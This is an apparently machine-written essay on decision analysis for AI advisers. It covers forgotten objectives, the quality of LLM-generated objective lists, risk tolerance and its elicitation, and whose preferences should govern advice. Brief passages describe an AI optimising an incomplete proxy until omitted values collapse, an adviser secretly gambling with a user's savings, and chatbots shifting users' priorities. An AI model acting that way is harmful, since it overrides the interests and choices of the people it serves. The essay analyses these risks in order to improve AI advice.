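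People often forget objectives that matter to them. Bond and colleagues asked 62 MBA students to list every objective relevant to choosing a business school, a choice they had all recently made. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked those that were relevant to them, and marked which of these they had already written down. On average, they ticked 13.6 objectives but had written down only 6.0 of these. When they ranked the objectives they had ticked, 71% had left at least one of their top five off their original list, and 10% had left off the most important one.

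Those students might have ranked their own ideas highly to look competent. A second study therefore had 70 executive MBA students do the ranking about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ideas were theirs. This time, 35% had missed their most important objective. In a third study, 28 students looking for summer internships had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. They still missed more than half of those they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed objectives at 6.8 on average and the ones they had thought of at 7.4.

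Keeney had also seen people overlook objectives in his work as a consultant. In 1995 he began working with Seagate Software, a company assembled from about a dozen acquisitions, and interviewed 12 of its executives for about an hour each about what the firm should achieve. Together they named 39 specific objectives, which the group agreed were the company's aims. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them, and only one had mentioned more than half.

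Ticking a box is easier than thinking of an objective, so some of the ticks may reflect politeness more than concern, but the high ratings make this unlikely for most of them. An irrelevant objective that the researchers included in the third study received only 2.9. However, Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse choices. An omission does no harm if all the options do equally well on the missing objective. For example, if Treatment B also caused numbness, the violinist could forget about her hands and still get the right advice.

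### Lists written by language models

If a list of possible objectives helps people to recognise their own, a language model could supply one for almost any decision. Simon and Siebert tested how good such lists are, using six published cases in which experienced analysts had worked out the objectives of an organisation or a policy. The subjects included building evacuation, cybersecurity and automated driving. For each case, a model produced one list from a simple request and another from a detailed prompt, which explained Keeney's nine properties and asked for fundamental objectives only. Simon and Siebert scored all 12 lists on the nine properties from 1 to 7, and researchers who had worked on the original papers reviewed the scores.

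The lists scored well on properties of individual objectives, with medians of 6.25 for understandable and 5 each for controllable, measurable and operational. They scored much lower on most properties of the set as a whole, with medians of 3 for nonredundant, 2.75 for both complete and decomposable, and 2 for concise. The median for essential was also low, at 3. The typical list had 20 items, many of them means objectives. For automated driving, the model suggested minimising response time, which matters because it makes the car safer, but omitted speed and comfort.

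The detailed prompt made little difference. It raised 15 of the 54 scores, ten of them by only half a point, and lowered six. Simon and Siebert got better results in two of the cases by adding Keeney's suggestions for thinking of objectives and then criticising the model's first attempt. The lists shrank to six items. In the cybersecurity case, the score for decomposable rose from 1.5 to 4.5 and the score for complete from 3 to 4. But writing the criticism takes more knowledge of decision analysis than most people who ask a chatbot for advice have.

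Keeney judged the two evacuation lists "better than most individuals could create", though unfit for a proper analysis because they mixed means with fundamental objectives. A patient trying to remember what she cares about can ignore 14 irrelevant items out of 20, but an automated adviser that weights all 20 and adds up the scores will count some concerns several times.

INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025), the publisher's announcement of the study, names GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and Grok-2 as models the researchers used, but every list they scored in the main comparison came from GPT-4o Mini, a smaller model. They ran only some of the prompts on the other models, to check that the pattern held. It broadly did, except that Gemini wrote shorter lists. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and nobody appears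 to have published a repeat of the test on the newer ones, so the scores may understate what current systems can do.

Kostina (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, compared models with human experts at identifying the values that people express in open-ended interviews. The models came close to the level at which experts agree with one another about which values were present, but struggled to reproduce the experts' rankings. This suggests that an adviser that infers objectives from a conversation would identify them reasonably well but weight them unreliably.

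Simon and Siebert recommend that people list their own objectives before seeing the model's suggestions, to avoid anchoring on them, and then merge the two lists. The model can then improve the wording of individual objectives, while a person removes overlaps and checks the whole list. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) gives another reason to write objectives down before consulting a chatbot. In its experiment, people discussed a conflict between their values with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a comparison group read fixed considerations written by the same models. The conversations temporarily shifted people's reported priorities toward personal concerns. Priorities normally change somewhat during any analysis, as Phillips found with his clients, but a person with no earlier list cannot tell how much of the change came from the chatbot.

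### Answering the question as posed

Most people who consult a chatbot describe a choice and ask what to do, rather than asking for a list of objectives. Their description already limits the options and objectives. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) compares answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with its author's preferred advice in four imagined situations. In one, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after ambiguous warnings from the safety team. The chatbots mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned how the executive was deciding. The author wanted them to suggest options between pausing and continuing, such as a 90-day pause with criteria for resuming, and to ask whether one person should decide this alone.

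The pattern was similar for an executive about to divide computing power between competing teams. A product manager who wanted to change careers got better answers, though the author would have liked more questions about why. This evidence is weak, since one person spent a couple of days on it and judged the answers against personal ideals, but it fits what Bond and colleagues found. If people forget half of their objectives, an adviser that accepts the question as posed will usually work from an incomplete set.

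An adviser that questions every request would soon become tiresome. In draft guidance, Forethought recommends that an adviser base its decision to challenge a request on the stakes and on whether the user would be grateful. It also recommends that the adviser openly raise ethical considerations the user has missed. In one scenario, a legislative aide asks which bills could pass and would appeal to voters, and the ideal answer separately mentions a pandemic preparedness bill that meets neither criterion. Mentioning the bill separately lets the aide decide how much weight to give the extra objective, whereas quietly moving the bill up the ranking would impose a weight the aide never chose.

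Chatbots also seem to start from different objectives. INSEAD Knowledge reports how several of them responded to the same workplace cases. ChatGPT based its recommendations on company policy and established process. Gemini emphasised transparency and workplace culture when the stakes were low, but moved quickly to formal safety procedures as the risk rose. A manager who consults only one chatbot may not notice that its answer depends on a particular order of priorities.

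### Optimising an incomplete set

Leaving out an objective does more damage when the adviser has more freedom to search for options. If there are only two treatments, the violinist can at worst get the wrong one. A system that could design new treatments, and scored them only on relief and recovery, would give no weight to protecting her hands. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designers of such systems to people who draft contracts, who also cannot put everything they intend into terms that someone else will act on.

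*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when leaving things a person cares about out of a machine's objective becomes ruinous. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and their utility increases with each one. Resources are limited, so only some combinations of attribute values are feasible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The machine is given a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes and increases with each one it includes. It then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

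If this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Were one of them any higher, the machine could lower it and use the resources this released to raise an attribute that the proxy does mention. That may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem says when it is not:

- The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
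- The conclusion is that for any incomplete proxy, any attribute it omits and any u, however low, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough.
- The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, the conclusion fails for at least some incomplete proxy.

The condition excludes, for example, a case with two attributes where utility is their sum and the only limit is that the sum cannot exceed 10. A machine that maximises the first attribute can keep reducing the second forever, but each unit lost from the second is gained in the first, so utility stays at 10. Usually people value further gains in an attribute less as they have more of it, or those gains require giving up more of the other attribute, so the exchange eventually stops being worthwhile.

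Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers specify only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure, the optimum for that proxy is about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. The loss is limited because diversity and well-being fall only to zero. The unlimited losses in the theorem are possible only if attributes can become far worse than that, so how alarming the theorem is depends on what the machine can affect.

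Two remedies for an incomplete proxy resemble what a good analyst already does. The first is for the machine to hold every unmentioned attribute constant so that it cannot trade any of them away, but this is difficult when nobody has listed them. The second is for the person to revise the proxy regularly so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at the time, measured by the utility gained per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. If it might waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Regular revision also gives people a chance to notice what they left out. For example, a violinist has a good chance of remembering to mention her hands if her adviser asks after each proposal whether she would dislike anything about it.

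### Options that no weights can rank

The additive model assumes that suitable weights exist and the analyst only has to find them. An adviser can learn weights by asking, and a group can combine its members' weights, but some philosophers deny that a person always has a definite set. Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that utility functions are problematic when objectives cannot be reduced to one another. He explores replacing these functions with partially ordered preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked.

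Philosophers call two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Their usual example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. They distinguish incommensurability from equality by imagining a slight improvement to one option. If the two were equally good, any improvement to one should make it the better choice. A slightly better chance of helping the war effort would still have left the student torn, so the options were not equal. His preferences violate completeness, the first of the four axioms behind expected utility.

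Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that systems designed as optimisers cannot detect such cases. These systems have two basic ways of handling several objectives. One is to combine the objectives into a single score, as the additive model does. Any two scores are either equal or unequal, so this method rules out incommensurability from the start. The other is to keep every option that no alternative beats on all objectives, a set engineers call the Pareto front. Treatments A and B are both on the front because each is better at something. But they would be there whether the patient clearly preferred one, found them equally good or could not compare them, so the front does not show which choices are hard.

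Wang thinks this matters for three reasons. If no single set of weights is correct, a system that needs one cannot be aligned with people who recognise this. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice difficult, much as they would distrust a student who left his mother without hesitation. And a system that learns from choices will misread some of them, because someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred Lisbon or may just have had to pick something. Wang notes that the argument does not apply directly to language models, which generate text about a choice without optimising over the real options. A chatbot can call a choice hard, but he doubts that it could reliably distinguish incommensurable options from equal or uncertain ones.

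A decision analyst can reply that nobody has to supply a single weight. Of the two treatments, A is better if relief has a weight above 0.7, and B is better if the weight is lower. If the patient considers any weight between 0.6 and 0.8 reasonable, the analyst reports that her preferences do not settle the choice and shows her what each answer would commit her to. This result also passes the philosophers' test. Raising A's score for relief from 0.9 to 0.92 lowers the dividing line only to about 0.69, so the weights she considers reasonable still favor different treatments. If she had held a single weight of exactly 0.7, the treatments would have tied at 0.69, and the small improvement would have made A better.

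Wang's proposal comes close to this. He imagines a system with many scoring rules that have slightly different weights. The system treats a choice as hard when the rules rank different options first. He builds on the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, who hold that options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. So the analyst's method can represent incommensurability if the adviser keeps the whole range of weights instead of replacing it with the midpoint. An adviser that used the midpoint of 0.7 would tell the patient that the treatments are equally good, which is not what she thinks.

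A range of weights can also arise because the patient has a definite preference that she has not yet worked out, or because the analyst measured it badly. More questions should narrow the range in those cases and leave it wide if the treatments are truly incommensurable for her, but an adviser that has asked only a few questions cannot tell which is true. If the patient has time to think, the adviser can show her the range and let her decide. A self-driving car cannot hand every hard choice back to its passenger, and Wang accepts that in such cases a system that simply picks may be more useful than one that recognises the difficulty.

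## Risk attitude

Two people who agree on how likely and how good every outcome is can still need different advice, because one minds uncertainty more. Suppose a client has an even chance of winning $100,000 or nothing. The gamble pays $50,000 on average, but she values it the same as a sure $38,000, which decision analysts call her certainty equivalent. The $12,000 difference is her risk premium, the average return she would give up to avoid the uncertainty. A client with a certainty equivalent of $50,000 would be risk neutral, and one with a higher certainty equivalent would be risk seeking.

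### Curvature and risk tolerance

In expected utility theory, risk aversion comes from the shape of a person's utility function for money. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, falling from 50 to 0 costs more utility than rising from 50 to 100 adds, so the gamble is worth less than a sure 50. The standard measure of risk aversion at an amount x is

−U''(x) / U'(x),

where U' is the slope of the utility function and U'' is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary unit of utility.

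Analysts often use exponential utility,

U(x) = −exp(−x/R),

because the measure is then 1/R at every amount, and one number describes the whole attitude. That number, R, is the risk tolerance. It is in the same units as the money, and a larger R means less aversion to risk. A person can estimate it roughly as the largest amount R for which they would accept an even chance of winning R or losing half of R. The certainty equivalent of the client's gamble is

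CE = −R · ln(½ + ½ · exp(−100/R)),

which is about 38 if R is 100 and 47.5 if R is 500.

Now someone offers the client a sure 42 in place of the gamble. Her R is 100, which makes the gamble worth 38 to her, so she should accept. An adviser built with an R of 500 recommends the gamble instead. It has the right odds and payoffs, and only its R is wrong. The gamble is the better choice only for people with a risk tolerance above about 154.

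Exponential utility fits badly when stakes vary widely. If R is $100,000, an even chance of winning any prize, even a billion dollars, is worth at most about $69,000 to the client. Exponential utility also implies that inheriting a fortune would not change what the client would accept in place of the gamble. An R that suits one decision may therefore be wrong for a much larger one.

### Pessimism and trade-offs

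A client who values the gamble at 38 may be risk neutral and think that the chance of winning is only 38%. An analyst can check by asking her to value the opposite bet, which pays 100 whenever the first pays nothing. A risk-neutral pessimist values the opposite bet at 62, whereas a risk-averse client who believes the odds are even values both bets at 38. The difference matters because evidence can correct a pessimistic probability, but it gives the client no reason to change her attitude to risk.

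Trade-offs between objectives differ from both because they arise even when nothing is uncertain. For example, a patient may prefer keeping a mild condition to spending a month in pain, knowing exactly what each would be like.

The losses of 1 and 10 in the medical example are utilities, so they already combine trade-offs with risk attitude. To separate them, suppose the patient considers a needless treatment as bad as a sure loss of $10,000 and a missed disease as bad as a sure loss of $100,000. If she is risk neutral, her threshold for treatment is still 1/11, or 0.091. Under exponential utility with risk tolerance R, the harm of losing an amount x is proportional to exp(x/R) − 1. If her R is $100,000, the two harms are 0.105 and 1.718, and the threshold falls to 0.058. An adviser with an R of $500,000 would use 0.084. If her probability of disease were 0.07, she should take the treatment,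 but the adviser would recommend against it. At the original probability of 0.2, both would choose treatment, so the mismatch does no harm.

### Paté-Cornell's argument

Paté-Cornell makes the case for disclosing and adjusting risk attitudes both in her essay on four real-life examples and in *Preferences in AI algorithms*, an article in the journal Risk Analysis (2024). Her argument has three premises:

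1. Every algorithm that makes or recommends decisions under uncertainty, "rational or not", contains a risk attitude in addition to its preferences among certain outcomes.
2. People can generally check facts, but there is no "right" risk attitude. Each decision maker may feel differently.
3. The people who build a system may not know who will use it, or may build it for a group whose members differ.

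An automated system's attitude to risk may not match its user's. Correcting a mismatch requires knowing both attitudes and being able to change the system's, so developers need to disclose the system's attitude and make it adjustable.

The first premise holds even for programmers who never think about risk. A programmer who has the system maximise average return makes it risk neutral, and one who has it plan for the worst case makes it extremely cautious. Paté-Cornell adds that the risk attitude depends partly on how people identify the options. For example, a medical system that offers a choice of two operations leaves out the option of living with the uncertainty.

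The premise is weaker if a risk attitude has to be a number that developers can publish. Any rule makes some choice between gambles and sure amounts, but it has a definite R only if its choices are consistent. Paté-Cornell assumes that analysts have written a utility function into the algorithm. Nobody writes one into a language model, although *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) finds that models' attitudes fall within a much narrower range than people's. In *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, a summary of the special issue that includes Paté-Cornell's article, Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues treat how to identify a tool's implied risk attitude as an open question.

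Not every risk attitude is acceptable. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of a driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the limit and cut across lanes. A self-driving car should not copy him. Developers can accept that no single attitude is right for everyone and still limit how far users may adjust the system.

Disclosure also has to be in a form that people can use. Few clients would know what an R of 500 means, but most could understand that the system would turn down a sure $47,000 for a 50% chance of $100,000, and could decide whether they would do the same.

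Adjustment also has a drawback, since the system has to know something about its user. *Position* (2025), a paper on overcautious health answers from language models, rejects personalisation partly because it would mean giving AI companies people's mental health, criminal and financial details. This is a strong objection to inferring users' risk attitudes from their records, but a weak one to letting users choose the setting themselves.

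### A patient, a skipper and a passenger

In Paté-Cornell's medical case, a patient's mammogram was essentially negative apart from a minor imaging problem. A needle biopsy was also negative, but the image was still somewhat fuzzy, and the AI system recommended a surgical test. Its designers had made it risk averse to protect patients. The patient declined the test after getting a second medical opinion.

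The patient's refusal, which Paté-Cornell presents as a mismatch of risk attitudes, has other possible explanations. Her family history may have led her to assign a lower probability to cancer, and her concern about infection and pain reflects how she weighed those harms against the benefits of surgery. Either could have led her to refuse even if her risk attitude had been identical to the system's. An analyst could have separated the explanations by running the system again with her own probability, then with her own losses, and seeing whether it still recommended surgery. Her later good health shows neither which explanation is right nor that she decided well.

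The skipper's case comes from the America's Cup, which Emirates Team New Zealand won in October 2024 with AI that helped design the boat and advised the skipper during races. When the system recommends changing course or trimming the sails, the skipper must decide whether to follow the advice or keep to the plan. The sensors may be wrong, the wind may shift, and a rival may do something unexpected or collide with the boat at a buoy. Paté-Cornell reports that the system was well aligned from the start because the owner, the skipper and to some degree the crew helped design it. But a skipper's risk attitude may change during the race, for instance when a competitor does unexpectedly well, and the best systems are kept secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they can adjust to such changes.

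Some changes in risk attitude are only apparent. Suppose a skipper cares only about winning and can either gain 10 seconds for certain or take an even chance of gaining or losing 30. If the boat is 20 seconds ahead near the finish, the safe option guarantees a win and the gamble loses half the time. If it is 20 seconds behind, the safe option guarantees a loss and the gamble wins half the time. The skipper should therefore play safe when ahead and gamble when behind, with the same preferences in both cases. An adviser that assumed a fixed risk tolerance for seconds would get one of these situations wrong, while one that used a utility for winning would get both right.

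Other changes in risk attitude are real. A skipper who has just avoided a collision may become more cautious for a while, and an adviser that adjusts at once may be responding to a temporary fear. Paté-Cornell recommends adjusting the system at the time of the decision if the situation requires it, but it would be safer for the skipper to say before the race which changes of mind the system should follow.

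Paté-Cornell imagines a knob that lets the passenger of an autonomous vehicle set its level of risk aversion. She sees a liability problem if the car crashes while the knob is set to a high risk tolerance. Other people on the road share the risk, so it is not obvious that the passenger's attitude should govern. It is also hard to decide what the knob should control. Most accidents involving autonomous vehicles in mixed traffic are rear-end collisions caused by conventional cars, often perhaps because of differences in speed. If turning the knob toward caution simply slowed the car, it might increase the danger. The knob would have to change how much weight the system gives to avoiding a crash, and leave the system to calculate the safest speed.

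In her military case, Paté-Cornell argues that commanders must be able to stop autonomous drones according to their own risk attitude, though she concedes that this may make the drones vulnerable and ineffective.

### Putting everything in dollars

Paté-Cornell measures all outcomes in a single unit, such as dollars, so that one utility function can cover them. She presents this as a simplification and acknowledges that a person's risk attitude may differ from one attribute to another. The single scale works poorly for a patient who gambles freely with her savings but never with her eyesight. If the patient would pay $100,000 to avoid an injury, the scale treats an even chance of the injury the same as an even chance of losing $100,000.

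Wealth causes a second problem. A patient ten times as rich as the first might dread both medical errors just as much but state amounts ten times as large, $100,000 and $1 million. An adviser that kept R at 100 would then recommend treatment whenever the probability of disease exceeded about 0.00008, or 1 in 13,000. R has to rise with the amounts, and setting it to 1,000 for the richer patient returns her threshold to 0.058. An adviser that learns what people would pay but uses the same risk tolerance for everyone can give very bad advice. Analysts can avoid both problems by eliciting a separate utility function for each objective, but they have to ask many more questions.

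### Finding out a person's risk attitude

Economists often infer risk attitudes from choices between lotteries. In a 2002 experiment, Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people ten choices between two options. Option A paid $2.00 or $1.60, and option B paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person picks A four times and then switches to B. Someone who still picks A in the sixth choice gives up 51 cents on average for a smaller gap between the two possible payments. Depending on the condition, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk averse.

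People's answers about hypothetical gambles predict their other choices poorly. Holt and Laury found that raising the stakes made people more cautious only when the money was real, so people facing hypothetical payoffs underestimated how much they would avoid risk. In a later review, Holt and Laury found that different methods of measuring risk aversion even ranked the same people differently.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* compares these lottery questions with two other sources of evidence. One is behaviour, such as someone's trades in an investment app. It involves the same kind of decision the AI system will make, but the record rarely includes the options the person considered and rejected. A user who bought a bond fund may never have looked at shares, and a system that assumes she rejected them will treat the purchase as evidence of caution.

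The other source is self-report. People remember particular episodes poorly and like to make themselves look good, but general questions work better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues surveyed 22,000 Germans and found that asking how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their overall attitude. Answers about smoking, traffic offences and sport were also informative, and predicted choices in experiments with real money.

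Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that actual behaviour is a more valid guide to risk attitudes than hypothetical choices, and that general self-reports are more reliable than preferences among lotteries. This is awkward for developers of language models, who most often learn preferences by asking people to rate or compare options, a method that resembles the lottery questions. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest first asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then assigning each user to one of five ready-made profiles based on the answer. A travel assistant would tell the most cautious users to arrive at the airport six hours before an international flight, and the boldest to arrive one hour before. It could then adjust to their travel choices without applying what it learned to their health or savings.

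Treating the domains separately makes sense because the German survey found correlations of only about 0.5 between risk attitudes in different areas of life, although one underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation. Clatterbuck and colleagues predict that their method may outperform methods based on learning alone, but they have not tested it.

A score out of 10 is also too coarse for some decisions. If the client in the earlier example rates herself 3, her adviser does not know whether her risk tolerance is above or below 154. An analyst would ask her about several simple gambles with stakes similar to those of the real decision, and would not expect her answers to agree exactly. If they implied a risk tolerance between 80 and 130, she should take the sure 42 whichever value in that range is correct. If they ranged from 80 to 300, the adviser should tell her that her answers do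 not show which option is better for her.

### People who reject expected utility

Some people's choices fit no value of R, or any other utility function. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of bets:

| | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

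Most people prefer A to B and D to C. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, preferring A to B means that 0.11 · u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 · u($5 million), and preferring D to C means that it is smaller. The two choices therefore violate independence, the fourth axiom behind expected utility.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that such choices can be rational. In her theory, a person starts with the value of the worst outcome, which is the least she can get, and adds the value of each possible improvement weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Expected utility is the special case in which r(p) = p. If r(p) is p², a coin toss to win 200 or lose 100 has a value of −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so she should refuse it, although its expected value is 50. The same r(p) produces Allais's pattern if nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0,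 1 and 2. The values are then 1 for A and 0.990 for B, and 0.012 for C and 0.020 for D.

Someone who weights outcomes this way knows that the coin is fair, so she is not a pessimist about probabilities. She is also not risk averse merely because extra money matters less to her. If r(p) is p^1.4 and her utility for money is linear, she values an even chance of $100,000 at about $38,000, as does the client with an R of 100. But she values an even chance of $1,000 at only about $380, while the client values it at $499. An adviser that had seen only their valuations of the large gamble could not tell them apart, and would misjudge one of them on small gambles.

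Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing how to choose*, raise an objection that bears on delegated decisions. Suppose a woman with Allais's preferences has to leave instructions for her stockbroker. There is an 11% chance that the broker will have to choose between a safe £1 million and a risky investment with a 10/11 chance of £5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Otherwise she gets £1 million. Telling the broker to play safe gives her bet A and telling him to take the risk gives her bet B (in pounds), so she tells him to play safe. Yet if she faced the choice herself, she might well prefer the risky investment. If she would play safe herself, the example can be changed so that she gets nothing in the 89% case. The instructions then amount to C and D, and she tells the broker to take the risk, so either way she wants him to choose differently from how she would.

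An AI agent acting for her would have the same problem, since the right choice would depend on whether it followed her earlier instructions or asked her at the time. Pettigrew and colleagues call this a bad feature of any theory that permits Allais's preferences. They also accept that their result depends on how uncertain she is about which decision she will face, and that a defender could deny that she is, or should be, uncertain in that way.

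Clatterbuck and colleagues would not have an assistant assume that any formal theory of risk is true of its user. The same person often buys both lottery tickets and insurance, which expected utility cannot easily explain, and may follow different rules in different situations. An adviser that aims to help her choose well, not just predict her choices, can show her how her choice between A and B conflicts with her choice between C and D under expected utility. If the bets depend on a draw from 100 tickets, 89 of them pay the same under A as under B, and those 89 also pay the same under C as under D. The other 11 offer an identical choice in both pairs. Some people will change one of their answers when they see this. For people who keep both answers, an adviser limited to expected utility will sometimes recommend an option that they have considered and rejected.

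### Copying or correcting loss aversion

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people actually choose, departs further from expected utility. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current situation, and dislike losses more than they enjoy equal gains. In a 1966 experiment, people were indifferent between no change and a gamble with a 65% chance of gaining 100 and a 35% chance of losing 100. If they weighed only gains against losses, a loss counted about 1.9 times as much as an equal gain.

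Exponential utility with an R of 162 explains the same indifference, so one such choice cannot show that someone is loss averse, but describing the choice differently can. Suppose we first take 100 from her, then let her choose between a certain 100 and a gamble with a 65% chance of 200 and a 35% chance of nothing. Overall, she still breaks even if she plays safe, and gains or loses 100 if she gambles, so someone with exponential utility remains indifferent. A loss-averse person who treats the first 100 as already gone sees only gains, values the gamble at 130 and takes it.

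An adviser that copied loss aversion would give different advice about the same outcomes depending on how someone described them. That is a good reason not to copy it automatically, but a loss can also hurt in ways that the final amounts don't capture. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two views of risk attitudes. On the first view, a risk attitude is a strategy for getting what a person values, so an adviser with a better strategy may replace it. On the second, people care about the risk itself, so an adviser that secretly gambles with their retirement savings deprives them of something even if the bet pays off.

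Retirement savings show how much may depend on an investor's attitude to risk. In a table of hypothetical returns for 1970 to 2014 from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 grows to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest loss was 14% for the conservative portfolio and 44% for the aggressive one. An investor whose only goal is a comfortable retirement, and who chooses the conservative portfolio because she has focused on the losses, may change her mind when she sees the final amounts. If she would lie awake after a 44% fall, the analysis should include that distress, and if she would panic and sell, it should not assume that she would end up with $892,000.

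An automated adviser can test whether an investor's caution is a preference by describing the same choice to her twice, once as gains and losses and once as final wealth. If she chooses the same portfolio both times, the adviser should respect her caution. If her choice changes with the description, the adviser does not yet have a preference to follow, and it should show her both answers and ask which one she stands by.

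## Whose preferences should govern the advice

Even when one person's wishes are known, they may not be the ones that should govern the advice, because other people may suffer the consequences, pay for them or be held legally liable. The decision maker whose preferences count could be the user, the people the decision affects, the organisation that deploys the system, its designer, or society, acting through a regulator.

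In the medical example, each party might assign different losses to the two errors. The patient's figures come from the earlier example, and the others are invented.

| Whose preferences | What changes the losses | Needless treatment | Missed disease | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | – | 1 | 10 | 0.091 |
| People around her | The disease is infectious | 1 | 20 | 0.048 |
| The hospital | Needless treatment wastes staff time | 4 | 10 | 0.286 |
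| The designer | Patients sue over missed disease | 1 | 30 | 0.032 |
| The regulator | It averages her losses with those of a patient who loses only 2 from a missed disease | 1 | 6 | 0.143 |

At her probability of 0.2, only the hospital would withhold treatment, but at 0.1 the regulator would too. Paté-Cornell's definition of alignment doesn't settle whose preferences should govern, because it takes the decision maker as given. The harm to an infected neighbour belongs in the analysis whoever decides. The designer's fear of lawsuits has a weaker claim to be included, since it concerns who pays for an error and not how much harm the error does.

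### The moral proxy problem

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf a self-driving car or a nursing robot makes its choices. She calls this the moral proxy problem. Her low-level agents are the people who would otherwise have faced each choice, such as users. Her high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, can control many systems at once. The argument has four premises:

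1. An artificial agent that cannot bear moral responsibility acts as a proxy for some person or group.
2. Its designers should frame each choice as it looks to that person or group. A user sees one choice, while a designer sees the combined results of many.
3. Someone who faces a single risky choice may reasonably be risk averse.
4. Someone who settles a large number of independent choices at once cannot reasonably be very risk averse about each of them, because the options with the higher expected value almost certainly produce a better total.

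A proxy for the user may therefore need to be risk averse in cases where a proxy for the designer should be risk neutral. One program cannot be both, so someone has to decide whose proxy it is.

A gamble with an even chance of gaining 200 or losing 100 gains 50 on average, but a user with exponential utility and a risk tolerance below about 208 should refuse it. If a designer's systems face 100 independent gambles of this kind, the average total gain is 5,000. They lose money overall only if they win 33 or fewer, and the probability of that is about 0.04%. A designer who sees all 100 cases therefore has good reason to accept every one.

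The economist Paul Samuelson argued in *Risk and Uncertainty* that people who refuse one favourable bet but agree to many repetitions misunderstand the law of large numbers. Exponential utility also rules out this combination of choices. A client with a risk tolerance of 100 would pay about 35 to avoid one of these gambles and about 3,550 to avoid all 100, even though the package almost never loses money. Few people would endorse that, but Thoma's argument does not depend on whether Samuelson is right. The user refuses one gamble and the designer accepts 100, so neither is inconsistent.

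Thoma's own example has the same odds. A rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Thoma expects many people to choose the certain rescue, and thinks this neither irrational nor immoral. Over 100 such emergencies, however, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the risk saves 150 on average. The chance that the risky policy saves fewer than 100 is again about 0.04%.

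### Correlated risks and separate losers

Thoma assumes that the repeated choices are independent. If a single coin decided all 100 gambles, the designer would have an even chance of losing 10,000. Even a much weaker correlation matters. If there is a 5% chance that a flaw in the shared software makes every gamble lose, the chance of an overall loss is at least 5% however many gambles there are, and each additional gamble makes that loss larger. Copies of the same model are likely to share mistakes, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* gives the flash crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as an example of what fast, numerous and correlated systems can do. When risks are correlated, a designer may have reason to be more cautious than any single user.

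The argument also holds only if the same person receives the gains and losses. If 100 users take one gamble each, about 50 of them lose 100, and the large total does not help them unless the winners share it. Even a very cautious user could accept an agreement made beforehand to split the total equally, because each user would gain 50 on average and have only a 0.04% chance of losing anything.

People can pool money in this way, but not health. The patient who equates the two errors with losses of $10,000 and $100,000 and has a risk tolerance of $100,000 should accept treatment when her probability of disease is 0.07. A hospital with 10,000 such patients would expect a total loss of $93 million if it treated them all and $70 million if it treated none. Treating none gives the lower total, but it would leave about 700 patients with a missed disease, and the others cannot share their good health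 with them.

This objection is weaker against the rescue centre's policy. A person who is equally likely to be any of the four victims has a 25% chance of rescue under the cautious policy and 37.5% under the risky one. Since she either survives or does not, she should prefer the higher chance whatever her attitude to risk.

Users can sometimes view their own choices as the designer does, in aggregate. Thoma accepts that a person who faces the same kind of risk very often may have reason to be risk neutral about each instance. An investor whose software makes a hundred small, independent trades for her should judge the software by the total result.

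### Proxies and tools

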